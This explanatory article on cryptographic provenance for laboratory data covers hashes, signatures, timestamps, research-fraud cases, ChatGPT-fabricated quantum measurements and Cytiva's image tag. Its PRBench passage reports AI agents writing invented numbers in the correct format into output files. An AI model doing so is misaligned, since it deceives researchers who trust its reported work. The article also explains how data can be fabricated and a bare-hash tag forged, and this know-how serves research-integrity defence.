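# Cryptographic provenance for laboratory data and research records when AI does much of the science

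## What hashes, signatures and timestamps prove

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, when, and what anyone has done to it since. Laboratories have long kept such records in dated notebooks and instrument logs, but outsiders who read them have to take the laboratory's word for them. Cryptographic provenance adds hashes, digital signatures and timestamps, which browsers also use to check websites, so that outsiders can detect some kinds of tampering.

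Scientists have taken an interest in this only recently. Readers could once infer from a good image that someone had run an experiment, because good images were hard to fake. For *Feasibility of technical solutions for the detection of falsified images in research*, a study for the publishers' association STM, Jones (2024) interviewed nine people from publishing, research, technology and microscopy companies. Jones warned that AI-made images are much harder to detect than copied or retouched ones. The study quotes Rongshan Yu of Xiamen University, who thought as early as 2022 that "we can no longer tell if the paper is real or fake". Jones proposed that journals stop judging images by appearance alone and that instruments certify images when they create them.

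One file is enough to show how that would work. A Western blot is a laboratory test for a protein: a researcher separates the proteins in several samples by size, transfers them to a membrane and adds antibodies, and the protein of interest appears as a dark band in each lane that contains it. An imager then photographs the membrane. Suppose that the imager writes the photograph to a file on 3 March and that the laboratory sends it to a journal in September. The editor might want to know four things:

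- Did the file come from this source, meaning the laboratory's own imager?
- Did it exist by this date?
- Has it changed since signing?
- Is what it says true? If lane 4 has no band, was the protein really absent from the sample?

### Hashing the image

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, which changes if any part of the file changes. Some products call it a digital fingerprint, which can be confusing because "fingerprint" also refers to codes designed to stay similar when an image changes a little. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies a widely used hash algorithm called SHA-256. SHA-256 pads the file to a suitable length, cuts it into 512-bit blocks and mixes each block in order into a running value. The value after the last block is the hash. It is always 256 bits long, usually written as 64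 characters, whatever the file's size.

Because every block feeds into the running value, a small change anywhere changes the final hash. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello", which differs by a single bit, begins 185f8db3. If someone darkens one pixel of the blot by one shade of grey, the new hash has no visible resemblance to the old one and doesn't show where the edit was or how much it mattered. Saving the image in another format also changes the hash, even if the picture looks identical, so a mismatch is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove fraud.

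NIST calls these algorithms secure because it is computationally infeasible to find a file that fits a given hash, or to find two different files with the same hash. The first protects against an outsider who would like to build a doctored blot that matches the hash of the real one. The second protects against a researcher in the laboratory who would like to prepare an innocent blot and a flattering blot with the same hash, deposit the hash, and decide later which file to show. If the world hashed a billion billion different files, the chance that any two of them shared a SHA-256 hash by accident would be about 4 in 10⁴².

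None of this helps much if the hash is stored next to the file. Someone who edits the blot can run SHA-256 on the edited version and replace the old hash with the new one, which will match. Jones points out that this follows from the design, since the function has to be public for anyone to check a file, and a forger can therefore use it too. A bare hash is good evidence only for someone who received it by a route the forger cannot reach, such as an editor who had it in an email in March. A signature avoids this problem by tying the hash to a secret the forger lacks, and an outside timestamp does so by leaving a copy of the hash in a statement the forger cannot rewrite.

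### Signing the hash

A digital signature is a code computed from a hash and a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key. A toy example can show the arithmetic of RSA, one of the older signature schemes.

Suppose the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, the secret key is 7, and the hash of the blot file is 4. To sign the hash, the imager raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, and keeps the remainder after division by 33. That remainder, 16, is the signature. The editor, who has only the public key, raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and also takes the remainder after division by 33. The result is 4, which matches the hash of the file, so the signature is valid. If someone changes a pixel and the hash becomes 9, the old signature still gives 4 and the check fails. To pass the check, the forger needs a signature that gives 9, and producing one requires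 the secret key.

The secret key is safe only as long as nobody can factor 33 into 3 × 11. Anyone who does can work out the secret key from the public key, because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1). Real RSA keys use numbers of six hundred digits or more, and real schemes also pad the hash before signing it. Elliptic-curve signatures, a newer family, are used the same way but rely on a different hard problem, and checking one gives a yes or no instead of the hash.

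In the system Jones outlines, software on the imager joins the photograph to its metadata (which instrument, what time, what settings), hashes the two together and signs the hash. The secret key stays on the instrument, where even its users cannot read it. This is capture-time signing, in which data are signed inside or beside the instrument at the moment of measurement. Content Credentials and attestation also use signatures. Content Credentials, the format that the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) defines, attach a signed record called a manifest to a media file. In attestation, protected hardware signs a statement of which program it ran.

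### Whose key is it?

The editor can now tell that whoever signed the blot held a particular secret key. But a public key is only a number. A forger can generate a new pair of keys in a second, sign a fake blot and send the public key with it, and the signature will verify.

The editor needs a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named person, device or organisation. The imager's certificate might give its manufacturer and model, and Jones suggests that editors compare such details with the author's account. If the certificate belongs to an imager in another city, or the signing time falls outside the study period, someone should ask why.

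A certificate is also signed, so checking it means establishing that its issuer can be trusted. Often the issuer has a certificate from another issuer, and the chain ends at one that the checking program accepts without further proof. The set of such issuers is the program's trust list, or trust store. Browsers have one built in. So does the free checking program from Cytiva, a company that makes blot imagers, but its list holds only Cytiva's own certificates, so it works only for Cytiva's images. A forger can make a certificate with the imager's name on it, and the program rejects it only because nobody on the trust list issued it. Maintaining the list is therefore as important as the mathematics. For a list that covers all makers, Jones considered one central database of instruments, which would be a single point of failure and a burden to keep up to date, and a network of registries modelled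 on the one behind the DOI codes that identify journal articles.

### Getting a date from outside

The imager can write a date into the metadata before it signs, but that date comes from the imager's own clock, which someone in the laboratory may be able to set. A trusted timestamp is a signed statement from an outside service that a given hash existed at a given time. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) describes how to request and issue one.

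The laboratory sends the service the hash of the blot. The service adds the time and a unique serial number, signs all of this with a key used only for timestamps, and sends the result back. The image never leaves the laboratory, which matters for unpublished work. The protocol also forbids the service to examine the hash, except to check its length, or to include the requester's identity in the timestamp. A timestamp therefore doesn't show who had the file or what the file contains. The service can include a margin of error. For example, a stamp of 14:00:00 with an accuracy of one second places the request between 13:59:59 and 14:00:01. Unless the service guarantees the order of its stamps, two stamps show which file was stamped first only if they differ by more than the sum of their margins.

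A timestamp of 3 March shows that the file existed by that date, but the file may be much older, since a laboratory can timestamp a ten-year-old blot image today. To show that a file is no older than a certain day, the laboratory has to include in it something that nobody could have known before then, such as a random number published that morning.

A timestamp can also keep a signature acceptable after its certificate is revoked, meaning that the issuer has declared the certificate no longer valid. Suppose a thief copies the imager's secret key in June and the issuer then revokes the certificate. In September the editor receives a signed blot dated March. The thief could have signed it in July and typed in any date. But if an outside service timestamped the signature in March, the signature predates the theft, and the editor can still accept it. Adams and colleagues give this as one of the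 main uses of the protocol.

### Chaining the records

A hash chain is a log in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one. If someone later alters or removes a laboratory record in the middle of the log, the hashes no longer match. The example below has three entries, with invented and shortened hashes.

| Entry | What the laboratory records | Hash of the entry before | Hash of this entry |
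|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March: blot image, file hash 7c1e | none | a41f |
| 2 | 4 March: contrast adjusted, new file hash 09d3 | a41f | 5be2 |
| 3 | 9 March: panel cropped for the figure, new file hash e6a8 | 5be2 | c970 |

Suppose someone replaces the image in entry 1. The altered entry now hashes to 38d0, but entry 2 still contains a41f, so anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch. To hide it, the forger has to put 38d0 into entry 2, which changes that entry's hash, then update entry 3 to match, and so on through the chain. A computer can do this easily, even with a million entries. A chain that a laboratory keeps to itself therefore has the same weakness as a bare hash stored beside a file.

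The hash chain starts to bind the laboratory once someone outside holds the latest hash. If the laboratory has c970 timestamped on 9 March, that timestamp fixes all three entries, because no rewritten version of the log will end in c970. The outside copy also makes it possible to detect entries deleted from the end of the log. Entries 1 and 2 alone form a consistent chain, so only someone who has seen c970 would notice that entry 3 is missing.

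A blockchain gives copies of the log to many independent computers so that no single organisation can rewrite it. Jones acknowledged the appeal but advised against using one for research images, because blockchains can become slow under heavy use and waste computing power, while certificates have established standards and predictable costs.

### What the answers rest on

The editor's questions about source, date and change now have answers, each of which holds under certain conditions. The question about truth has none.

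| Question | What answers it | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Did the file come from this source? | Signature, certificate and trust list | Only the source can use the secret key; the issuer checked whom it certified; the trust list is sound; nobody can forge the signature scheme |
| Did it exist by this date? | Trusted timestamp | The service is honest, with a correct clock and a safe key; nobody can forge its signatures or defeat the hash function |
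| Has it changed since signing? | Hash and signature | Nobody can defeat the hash function or forge the signature; the editor has the right public key |
| Is what it says true? | Nothing in cryptography | |

People who use these tools tend to worry about keys and issuers and take the mathematics for granted, which became harder to do in December 2026. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that on 2 December the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, meaning algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, although officials saw no immediate threat. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some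 of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms but said that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects reactions, including advice from Matthew Prince, chief executive of the network company Cloudflare, to assume that anything built on RSA or elliptic curves is affected.

Trust lists are already changing in response. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Chrome will stop accepting certificate issuers whose keys use ECDSA P-256, a common elliptic-curve scheme, from 15 March 2027. Chrome is dropping these issuers because of their algorithm, not because of misconduct, and every website whose certificate depends on such a key will need a new certificate.

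Websites can replace their certificates within weeks, but a research record may have to last for decades, and no one can go back to 2024 to re-sign a measurement with the instrument that made it. If the record's signature scheme is broken, anyone can forge a signature just like the original. An archive can protect the record by obtaining a new timestamp before that happens, signed with a stronger algorithm and covering the file, its old signature and its old timestamp. Later forgeries will lack the new timestamp. Hashes look less exposed for now, because Prince's warning covers signature and encryption schemes but not hash functions. This is an inference, since the details are secret.

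Newer algorithms can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. No production system was at risk. Still, a laboratory that sets up signing today would do well to record which algorithm made each signature and to plan for replacing that algorithm.

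### The question that stays open

The checks on the blot can all succeed, showing that it came from the right imager on the right day and that no pixel was altered. The researcher may still have loaded the wrong sample into lane 4, by accident or on purpose. The signature covers the bytes that left the imager's sensor, but the connection between those bytes and a protein in a mouse depends on how a person handled the sample. A stronger algorithm would not help, because no signature algorithm takes the sample as an input.

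*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft, which helped found C2PA, states that "validated provenance data is not proof that the content is true" and that whether to believe the content depends on how much one trusts the signer. Jones separates authenticity (the image comes from a particular instrument) and integrity (no undeclared alteration) from veracity, and calls veracity "too high of a bar for any quality control mechanism" because it would also require honesty and infallibility.

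Signatures do have some indirect bearing on whether data are true. A laboratory that has signed and dated its raw file can no longer swap it when someone questions the results, and a fabricator has to stage a false measurement on a real instrument instead of prompting an image generator. This makes fraud harder, especially for paper mills that sell fake articles in bulk, but a determined individual can still cheat.

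### Four gaps

In practice, provenance usually fails through one of four gaps, and only the gap involving keys has much to do with cryptography.

Data can be false before it is signed, as with a mislabelled lane or a photograph of a fake picture on a screen. Much laboratory data also comes from sources that can't sign it. Jones mentions analogue devices, numbers typed into spreadsheets by hand and equipment that researchers built themselves. A signature added afterwards can reveal later changes to such data, but it proves nothing about what happened before signing.

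Signing keys can also be stolen or misused. In October 2026 a researcher reported that he had the secret keys behind eight certificates of eMudhra, an Indian company that issued certificates for websites. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) recounts how he proved it by signing a short message with each key. The keys were weak, so he had not needed to break into anything. Greig's *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* (2026) reported that one key was the number four instead of a random 384-bit number. Anyone who guessed it could have issued a certificate for any website, and browsers would have accepted it because eMudhra was on their trust lists. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) describes how Chrome blocked the hashes of the eight public keys, which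 disabled every certificate that shared them. eMudhra left the web certificate business within the week.

Someone can also misuse a key without stealing it, by getting the signing software to sign a file from elsewhere. Young and colleagues therefore argue that an ordinary offline camera cannot give high-confidence provenance, and that devices need a secure enclave, an isolated part of the hardware that protects the key.

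The third gap, leaving out results, also occurs in honest laboratories. A senior researcher told Jones that the blot in a paper is rarely typical, and is more likely to be the one that the authors "spent three months getting". If the imager signed all forty attempts at a blot, the published one would pass every check, but so would the thirty-nine left out. A hash chain over the imager's whole log would show that the other attempts exist, but only to a reader who has the log, and only if the laboratory made them on that imager.

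Last, signatures and certificates may go unchecked. Firefox and Chrome blocked the eMudhra certificates on 17 October, Apple on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th. But *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* notes that many other programs never look up whether an issuer has revoked a certificate, and went on accepting these until someone updated the software. A journal can fail in the same way if a signature arrives with the manuscript but no one on the staff has the job of running the free program that checks it. Jones wants the check built into the software for submitting papers, so that nobody has to remember to run it.

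## Two cases of data with no real source

Many provenance checks look for changes to genuine data, but some data have no genuine original because nobody made the measurements or kept the records behind them. A graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) apparently invented a large company experiment, and two eminent economists praised his paper before coming to doubt it. Two researchers at the University of Pittsburgh openly used ChatGPT to imitate physics measurements, to find out how realistic the results could look and what evidence would still expose them.

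### The unnamed materials company

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) began to circulate among economists in late 2024. It described a large, unnamed US company that had given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing new materials. Toner-Rodgers wrote that the company introduced the tool in three waves from May 2022 and assigned teams to the waves at random, so he could compare scientists who had the tool with similar scientists who were still waiting for it. That is about as good as evidence from a real workplace gets.

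By his account, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, patent filings rose by 39%, and product prototypes rose by 17%. Output rose by 81% among the top tenth of scientists and hardly at all among the bottom third. The tool automated 57% of the work of generating ideas, and 82% of the scientists said they were less satisfied with their jobs. A footnote gave MIT's ethics approval number for his survey and thanked Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, and David Autor, a leading labour economist, for their guidance.

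The paper spread quickly even though it had not been peer reviewed. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* notes that the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service both referred to it.

*An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* (Dugan and Lahart, Wall Street Journal, November 2025) describes how Charles Elkan's doubts led to an investigation. Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who had also worked at Amazon and Goldman Sachs, thought the tool sounded too good for its supposed date. The only US materials companies he knew of with that many scientists were 3M and Corning, and he could not see why either would keep such a success quiet. On 5 January 2025 he wrote to Autor and Acemoglu, who started to investigate and took the matter to MIT's Committee on Discipline in February.

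Specialists could have spotted problems from the paper's text alone. In *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blog post from the day MIT disowned the paper, the materials scientist Ben Shindel listed signs he thought readers should have noticed. Few companies do research on everything from metal alloys to biomaterials, and it seemed odd that one would run a randomised trial on its own staff and then give the results to a first-year student. Nearly every measure was clearly positive. The paper also scored how much each new material resembled known ones by comparing the positions of atoms. Shindel objected that new alloys and new polymers differ from their relatives by very different amounts, so one scale cannot cover both without a lot of extra work, which the paper did not describe. He admitted that he had the benefit of hindsight, but noted that Robert Palgrave, a frequent critic of claims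 about AI and new materials, had been sceptical when the paper first appeared.

MIT announced its conclusion on 16 May 2025. In MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), the Committee on Discipline states that it has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT asked the preprint server arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn, because the author had not made the request himself. MIT did not publish the review, citing student privacy.

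The student gave classmates a different account, Dugan and Lahart report. He said that the data were real and that he had faked a data-use agreement after the company tried to pull out. Corning and 3M told the newspaper that they had neither run the experiment nor shared data with him. The reporters also compared two drafts from 2024. The scientists worked in 421 teams in the April draft and 221 in the September draft, and the share of ideas that came from AI fell from "more than three-quarters" to 57%.

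Nobody has shown that AI made the data, and someone with a statistics package could have invented such a dataset at any time in the past few decades. The case is relevant because so many able people accepted the data without checking its source.

Brunet (2026), in *23 More Academic Scandals*, quotes the retraction notice of another paper that Toner-Rodgers had written with a co-author. The co-author asked for the retraction because "key results in the paper cannot be independently verified". Apparently even the co-author did not have records good enough to confirm them.

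### The record that was missing

The data supposedly came from a company's own databases, so no laboratory instrument could have signed them. The advisers had no statement from the company that it had supplied this file to this student. The company could have hashed the file on the day of delivery, signed the hash with a key whose certificate named the company, and had an outside service timestamp the signature. The student would then have given the file and signature to his advisers, who could have checked them in seconds. If they had asked for this before he first presented the work, at an MIT lunchtime seminar in June 2024, the problem would have come up eleven months before MIT disowned the paper.

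Such a check could still have gone wrong. In January 2025 Corning complained to the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency that settles disputes over domain names, about the address corningresearch.com. The agency found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it. Nobody has established publicly what he used it for, but whoever controls such an address can send convincing emails from it. They can also get a valid certificate for it, because an ordinary website certificate shows only that the holder controls the domain. The advisers would therefore have needed a certificate that named the company itself, or a public key obtained without the student's help. A phone call to Corning's legal department would have worked just as well.

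Confidentiality need not have prevented a check, because one person at MIT could have verified the signature in private, and the paper could have printed the hash without naming the company. Printing the hash in each draft would also have shown whether the drafts used the same file. When the number of teams nearly halved between April and September, the student's advisers could have asked whether the company had sent new data or he had changed his analysis.

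A company might sign poor or exaggerated records, but it would hardly sign for an experiment that it never ran.

Dugan and Lahart report that MIT's economists have since discussed looking at students' raw data. That would help most if raw data are harder to invent than finished results.

### Quantum measurements from ChatGPT

In *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI*, Frolov and Kravchenko (2026) synthesized data for experiments on quantum electronic devices, mainly with a GPT-5.4 version of ChatGPT's Data Analyst tool. Their main examples were a complete set of invented measurements, a slightly altered real dataset, and a copy of an instrument's noise.

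The invented data described a transmon, a superconducting circuit that several companies use as the basic unit, or qubit, of a quantum computer. Physicists who report a new transmon usually publish a few standard measurements, and ChatGPT invented four of them. The first showed how the qubit and a nearby microwave resonator affect each other as a voltage tunes the qubit. The second showed the frequencies at which the qubit absorbs energy. The other two showed Rabi oscillations, in which a microwave signal drives the qubit back and forth between its two lowest energy states. ChatGPT also added noise and the kind of sudden jumps that stray charges cause in real devices.

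What makes the set convincing is that the plots agree with each other and with the physics. In the simulated device, the step from the lowest energy state to the next corresponds to a frequency of 6.578 GHz. The step after that is smaller by 0.380 GHz, so it corresponds to 6.198 GHz. Two photons can lift the qubit through both steps at once if each supplies half the total:

(6.578 + 6.198) / 2 = 6.388 GHz

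A real transmon with these properties should therefore also absorb weakly 0.190 GHz below its main frequency, but only when the microwave signal is strong. The synthetic plot shows this second dip on the correct side, and only at higher power. A referee who did this calculation would probably be reassured, but the agreement shows only that the same textbook equations produced both features.

ChatGPT needed no special training on laboratory data because, as Frolov and Kravchenko point out, physicists often choose to publish the data that simple models fit best, and a language model can write a program that calculates those models. They made similar data for quantum dots, for narrow channels called quantum point contacts, and for an entangled state of three qubits. They found that ChatGPT may leave out parts of the physics of real devices, such as jumps to a transmon's higher energy levels,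 and that a specialist might notice the omission.

The altered dataset is more worrying because most of it was real. It came from a published experiment on nanowires coated with a superconductor, which physicists study in the hope of finding Majorana zero modes, predicted states that could store quantum information and protect it from disturbance. One expected sign of these states is a peak in electrical conductance that stays at zero voltage while the magnetic field changes. The original data had two peaks that moved with the field and crossed at zero voltage at about 0.3 tesla. Physicists considered these peaks ordinary because they moved. ChatGPT added a steady peak that began near the crossing and blended smoothly into the surrounding data, changing only a vertical strip a few pixels wide. A further alteration raised the signal outside the crossing lines to imitate another change that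 theory predicts. Together, the alterations made an ordinary measurement look like evidence of a major discovery.

The noise came from a lock-in amplifier, an instrument found in many physics laboratories that picks a weak signal of known frequency out of a noisy background. Frolov and Kravchenko recorded a common model while it sat idle, for 10 to 15 minutes at each of three settings. ChatGPT then generated new noise with the same frequency spectrum. The individual readings differ from the real ones, but comparing the spectra would show no difference. Noise might otherwise have been a useful clue, since ChatGPT had generated the noise in the transmon plots without matching it to any particular instrument.

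Frolov and Kravchenko judged the realism of these data themselves and did not show them to referees who were unaware of their origin. Reeves-McLaren and Moth-Lund Christensen (2025), in *Data integrity in materials science in the era of AI*, describe a blind survey in which 250 scientists looked at pairs of real and AI-made microscope images of nanomaterials. For most pairs, between 40% and 51% of them picked correctly, which is no better than chance. The fakes took less than an hour to make with publicly available tools.

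### Spotting fabricated data afterwards

Software may be able to detect fabricated data that experts cannot spot by looking. Psychologists and clinical researchers developed statistical checks for suspicious data well before generative AI. One that Frolov and Kravchenko cite, the GRIM test, checks whether a reported average is possible. Suppose 25 people answer a question with whole numbers from 1 to 7. Their total is a whole number, so the average must be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04. An average of 3.44 or 3.48 is possible, but 3.47 is not, and an author who reports it has made a mistake or invented the number.

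The test catches people who make up averages, but not someone who generates 25 individual answers and then calculates their average, because that average will always be possible. Frolov and Kravchenko raise a similar objection to statistical detection, that AI-assisted fabrication can take the known checks into account.

Recent work suggests that language models can generate patient records with averages close to those of real patients. To support early research when access to patient data is restricted, Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, gave three language models summary statistics from real hip-fracture patients and asked each to generate 1,000 artificial records. In the better-matching of the first two datasets, the averages were off by 0.027 standard deviations, and in the other by 0.164. The models had been given the correct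 averages, so matching them was the easy part. Relationships between variables that nobody described to the models are a better place to look for errors, and Momosaki and colleagues tested those separately.

Honest errors also make consistency checks less useful for finding invented data. Reeves-McLaren and Moth-Lund Christensen cite findings that 20% to 30% of analyses in common materials techniques contain basic inaccuracies. In another study, which covered more than 3,000 papers in the journal *Organic Letters*, only 40% had error-free mass measurements. If 4 papers in every 100 contain invented data, and a check flags all of those and a quarter of the honest ones, the editor has 28 papers to investigate, 24 of which contain only honest mistakes. Data that a program calculated from equations may well contain fewer such errors than honest data, so the check could miss the fabrications and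 still flag the honest papers.

This makes the scale of fabrication hard to measure. Reeves-McLaren and Moth-Lund Christensen cite a report of around 800 papers from paper mills in crystallography and chemistry journals, and another that found inappropriately duplicated images in 3.8% of published biomedical papers. Some of those duplications are careless mistakes, so the second figure is not a rate of fraud. *Problematic Paper Screener*, an article in The Conversation by researchers who run a program of that name, reports nearly 19,000 papers with at least five "tortured phrases" each. These are odd substitutes for standard terms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence", and they often come from software that rewords copied text to hide plagiarism.

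All of these numbers include only cases that somebody caught, most of them crude. There is no comparable figure for AI-made measurements. Reeves-McLaren and Moth-Lund Christensen found that the Retraction Watch database, which lists almost 60,000 retractions and similar notices, had no records specifically about the use of AI to manipulate or fabricate data. Such fabrication could be rare, or it could be going undetected. The survey of microscope images makes the second explanation hard to dismiss.

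### The case for sharing everything

Frolov and Kravchenko recommend that scientists share much more of their primary data, along with their code and details of sample preparation. A typical paper on quantum devices shows 5 to 10 datasets out of hundreds or thousands, so a forger has to produce only a few good plots. Forging the full record of a study would take much more effort. The record can cover months of work and thousands of files, totaling anywhere from hundreds of megabytes to terabytes. Each file has several columns of readings as well as temperatures, magnetic fields, times and instrument settings, all of which have to be consistent with each other.

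Each device has its own pattern of peaks, dips and shifts, which recurs from one measurement to the next and which Frolov and Kravchenko compare to a fingerprint. This makes forgery harder, because someone who adds a false peak to one file has to add it, with the right changes, to every later file where it should appear. In their tests, ChatGPT could not keep this up. Gigabytes of data would not fit into its context window, the amount of material a model can take in at once. It also lost track of changes it had already made and could not reliably go back to an earlier version.

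They considered several alternatives and thought each was weaker. Developers of software that detects synthetic data and developers of software that produces it would keep trying to outdo each other, and a detector would have very little to find in an alteration a few pixels wide. AI companies could put hidden watermarks in the data their models generate, but a forger could switch to another company's model or scramble the data afterwards.

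Their objection to blockchains applies to every technique in the previous section. Software could alter each file shortly after the measurement, before the file is hashed, and the blockchain would then protect the altered version. Signing at the instrument instead tries to leave no time for the alteration.

### Whether the barrier will last

The argument for sharing depends on forgers being unable to produce long, consistent records, and the evidence for that is the failure of one consumer tool. More capable agents now work differently. *HERA* (Gomez, Bittner and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that measures quantum devices in a real laboratory. It keeps its measurements, code and reasoning in files and notebooks, so it does not have to hold everything in its context window. In a blind trial, it worked out how the layers were stacked in two graphene devices, and both answers matched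 the conclusions a human expert had sealed beforehand. Two of its sessions, with Anthropic's model Fable 5, took 13 and 14 hours of active work.

Losing track of a long task is therefore much less of an obstacle than it was for Frolov and Kravchenko's tool. But Gomez and colleagues did not ask their agent to forge anything. It was measuring a real graphene device, whose readings agreed with each other because they came from the same object, whereas a forger's software has to make its invented readings agree. Physical knowledge mattered too. When the researchers took away the laboratory's collected protocols and references, two models each based their conclusion on four lines of evidence, and the expert judged two of the four wrong. A forger without such knowledge would presumably make similar mistakes, although a dishonest member of the laboratory would have it.

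Some evidence from earlier in 2026 supports Frolov and Kravchenko. *PRBench* (2026), a test in which agents try to reproduce physics papers, describes agents that ran into trouble with a simulation and filled the output files with invented numbers in the correct format. In one task several key results were wrong by orders of magnitude, which the paper attributes partly to agents drifting from their instructions over long tasks. These agents were cutting corners, not trying to fool a careful reader, so their failures are weak evidence of what a determined forger could do. *PRBench* also warns that such files are not easy to recognise from the final output alone.

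None of these studies had a strong agent forge months of laboratory records and then let specialists look for the flaws. Until one does, it is best to assume that full sharing makes forgery harder, but by an unknown amount. Frolov and Kravchenko call sharing a solution "for the time being" and say that the tool improved considerably between their first tests in 2023 and their paper in 2026. Sharing offers less protection as AI gets better at physics. A digital signature does not have this problem, because even a model that understands transmons perfectly lacks the instrument's secret key.

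Sharing also works only if somebody reads the files. Few referees have time to read thousands of them, and specialists who do may disagree. Gomez and colleagues found that two experts who graded the same 145 statements from the agent's sessions gave the same grade to 65% of them. AI systems could do some of the reading, but they can be too trusting. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), misleading open datasets led research agents astray in about half of 450 runs, and the agents detected the problem in 6%. Some data also cannot be made public, and the unnamed materials company, had it existed, would surely have refused to share its data.

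Frolov and Kravchenko treat shared data and blockchain records as competing answers, but each covers a weakness of the other. Suppose a laboratory timestamps the hash of its growing archive every evening and publishes the whole archive with the paper. A forger can no longer wait until the study ends, decide what the result should be and build the files to match. The forger has to produce the false data day by day, before anyone knows which measurements will matter. By Frolov and Kravchenko's own reasoning, altering data in real time is then difficult, because each new measurement of the device has to agree with every false one already on record.

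## Signing data at the laboratory instrument

If a laboratory timestamps its files every evening, someone could still alter them in the few hours before. Signing at the instrument closes most of that gap, provided the instrument holds a secret key that its users can't copy. Cytiva's blot imagers come close to this. They write a code into every image file, which the company's free Image Integrity Checker reads. But it is hard to find out whether a secret key protects that code, and without one the check is much less useful to a journal.

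### The code in Cytiva's images

Cytiva introduced the code in an edition of its ImageQuant 800 imager for laboratories that develop or test medicines, which have to follow strict rules on records. The *Amersham ImageQuant 800 GxP User Manual* (2021) calls it an "integrity tag". Cytiva's analysis software reads the tag to confirm that nobody edited the image after capture. The tag is a SHA-256 hash, according to *Image integrity checker*, the product page for Cytiva's free checking program. The program works on images from ImageQuant 800 imagers and Typhoon laser scanners with recent enough software. According to Cytiva's *Ensuring image integrity in scientific research* (2024), it can check up to a thousand images in seconds, and researchers can send a journal the resulting "certificate of authenticity" with the raw image.

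Jones describes the same code as a digital signature and writes that the checker comes loaded with Cytiva's public-key certificates. In a later article for The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, he called it an "encrypted hash". Cytiva's manuals and web pages call it a hash, a checksum or a fingerprint, and its data sheet for the imager calls the check a "digital handshake". None of these Cytiva documents mentions a secret key behind the code, and the certificate of authenticity reports on an image without identifying who holds a key.

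Cytiva states in the manual that the imager has no need for electronic signatures, but it is responding to a US drug regulation. Under that regulation, an electronic signature is a person's approval of a record, with a printed name, a date and a meaning such as "review". An imager could sign every file with a secret key and still have no electronic signatures in this sense.

Suppose first that the tag is a bare hash, which the imager writes into the file beside the pixels. A researcher who darkens a band can then replace the tag with a new hash, and the file will pass verification. The researcher only needs to know exactly which bytes the imager hashes, and can work this out from a few genuine images by hashing different selections of bytes until the results match the tags.

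A keyed hash would be slightly better. The imager would mix a secret number into the calculation, and nobody without the number could produce the right tag. However, the checker needs the same number to repeat the calculation, and anyone can download the checker, so a skilled programmer could probably extract the number.

With a true digital signature, the checker needs only the public key, so taking the checker apart doesn't help a forger. The forger would have to copy the secret key from the imager or get the imager's software to sign a doctored file.

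The published evidence suggests that Cytiva uses a hash without a well-protected key. A Japanese flyer for Cytiva's *Image integrity checker* offers owners of older ImageQuant 800 imagers a free upgrade to the version that works with the checker, so the feature seems to have been added through software. That software runs on a Windows computer, which connects to the imager by USB cable and which laboratories may replace. A key stored there would be much easier to copy than one in a protected chip. In *Elevating research standards*, a sponsored Labroots article from January 2026, Cytiva still described a hash that works like a fingerprint. But Jones interviewed people from microscopy companies and may have learned something that Cytiva hasn't published.

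Even a bare hash is useful inside a laboratory. People share folders, adjust the contrast of an image and save a copy, and a year later the tag identifies the original when nobody knows which file it is. Cytiva also designed the regulated edition for a "closed system", where the people responsible for the records control access. Careless edits are a common risk there, and a bare hash detects them.

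A journal gets its files from the person with the strongest motive to alter them, so a hash alone offers little protection against fraud. If the tag turns out to be a signature, an editor could conclude that the file probably came from a Cytiva imager and hasn't changed since. The date would still be in doubt, because it comes from the laboratory computer's clock.

Editors should run the checker themselves, because a report submitted with a manuscript is an ordinary document that a forger can type without owning an imager. They also need the original file, since the cropped figure in the paper won't match any tag, and they then have to compare the figure with the file by eye. They also can't rely on the authors' analysis software to have caught a problem. Cytiva's *ImageQuant TL 10.2 Privacy and Security Manual* states that the standard version can't detect modified data. The regulated version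 can, but only after someone has added the file to it.

### Adding a signature to an old PCR machine

Clement Heyd and Arbion Halili wanted a secret key on a machine whose maker had not provided one. They chose the ThermoFisher 7500 Fast, which performs PCR (polymerase chain reaction). The machine repeatedly copies a chosen stretch of DNA and measures a glow that grows with the number of copies. Under ideal conditions, the copies double every cycle. If one sample's glow crosses a set threshold at cycle 24 and another's at cycle 27, the first sample began with 2³ = 8 times as much of the target DNA. Someone who changes 27 to 24 in a results file can therefore make a sample appear to have started with eight times as much target DNA as it did.

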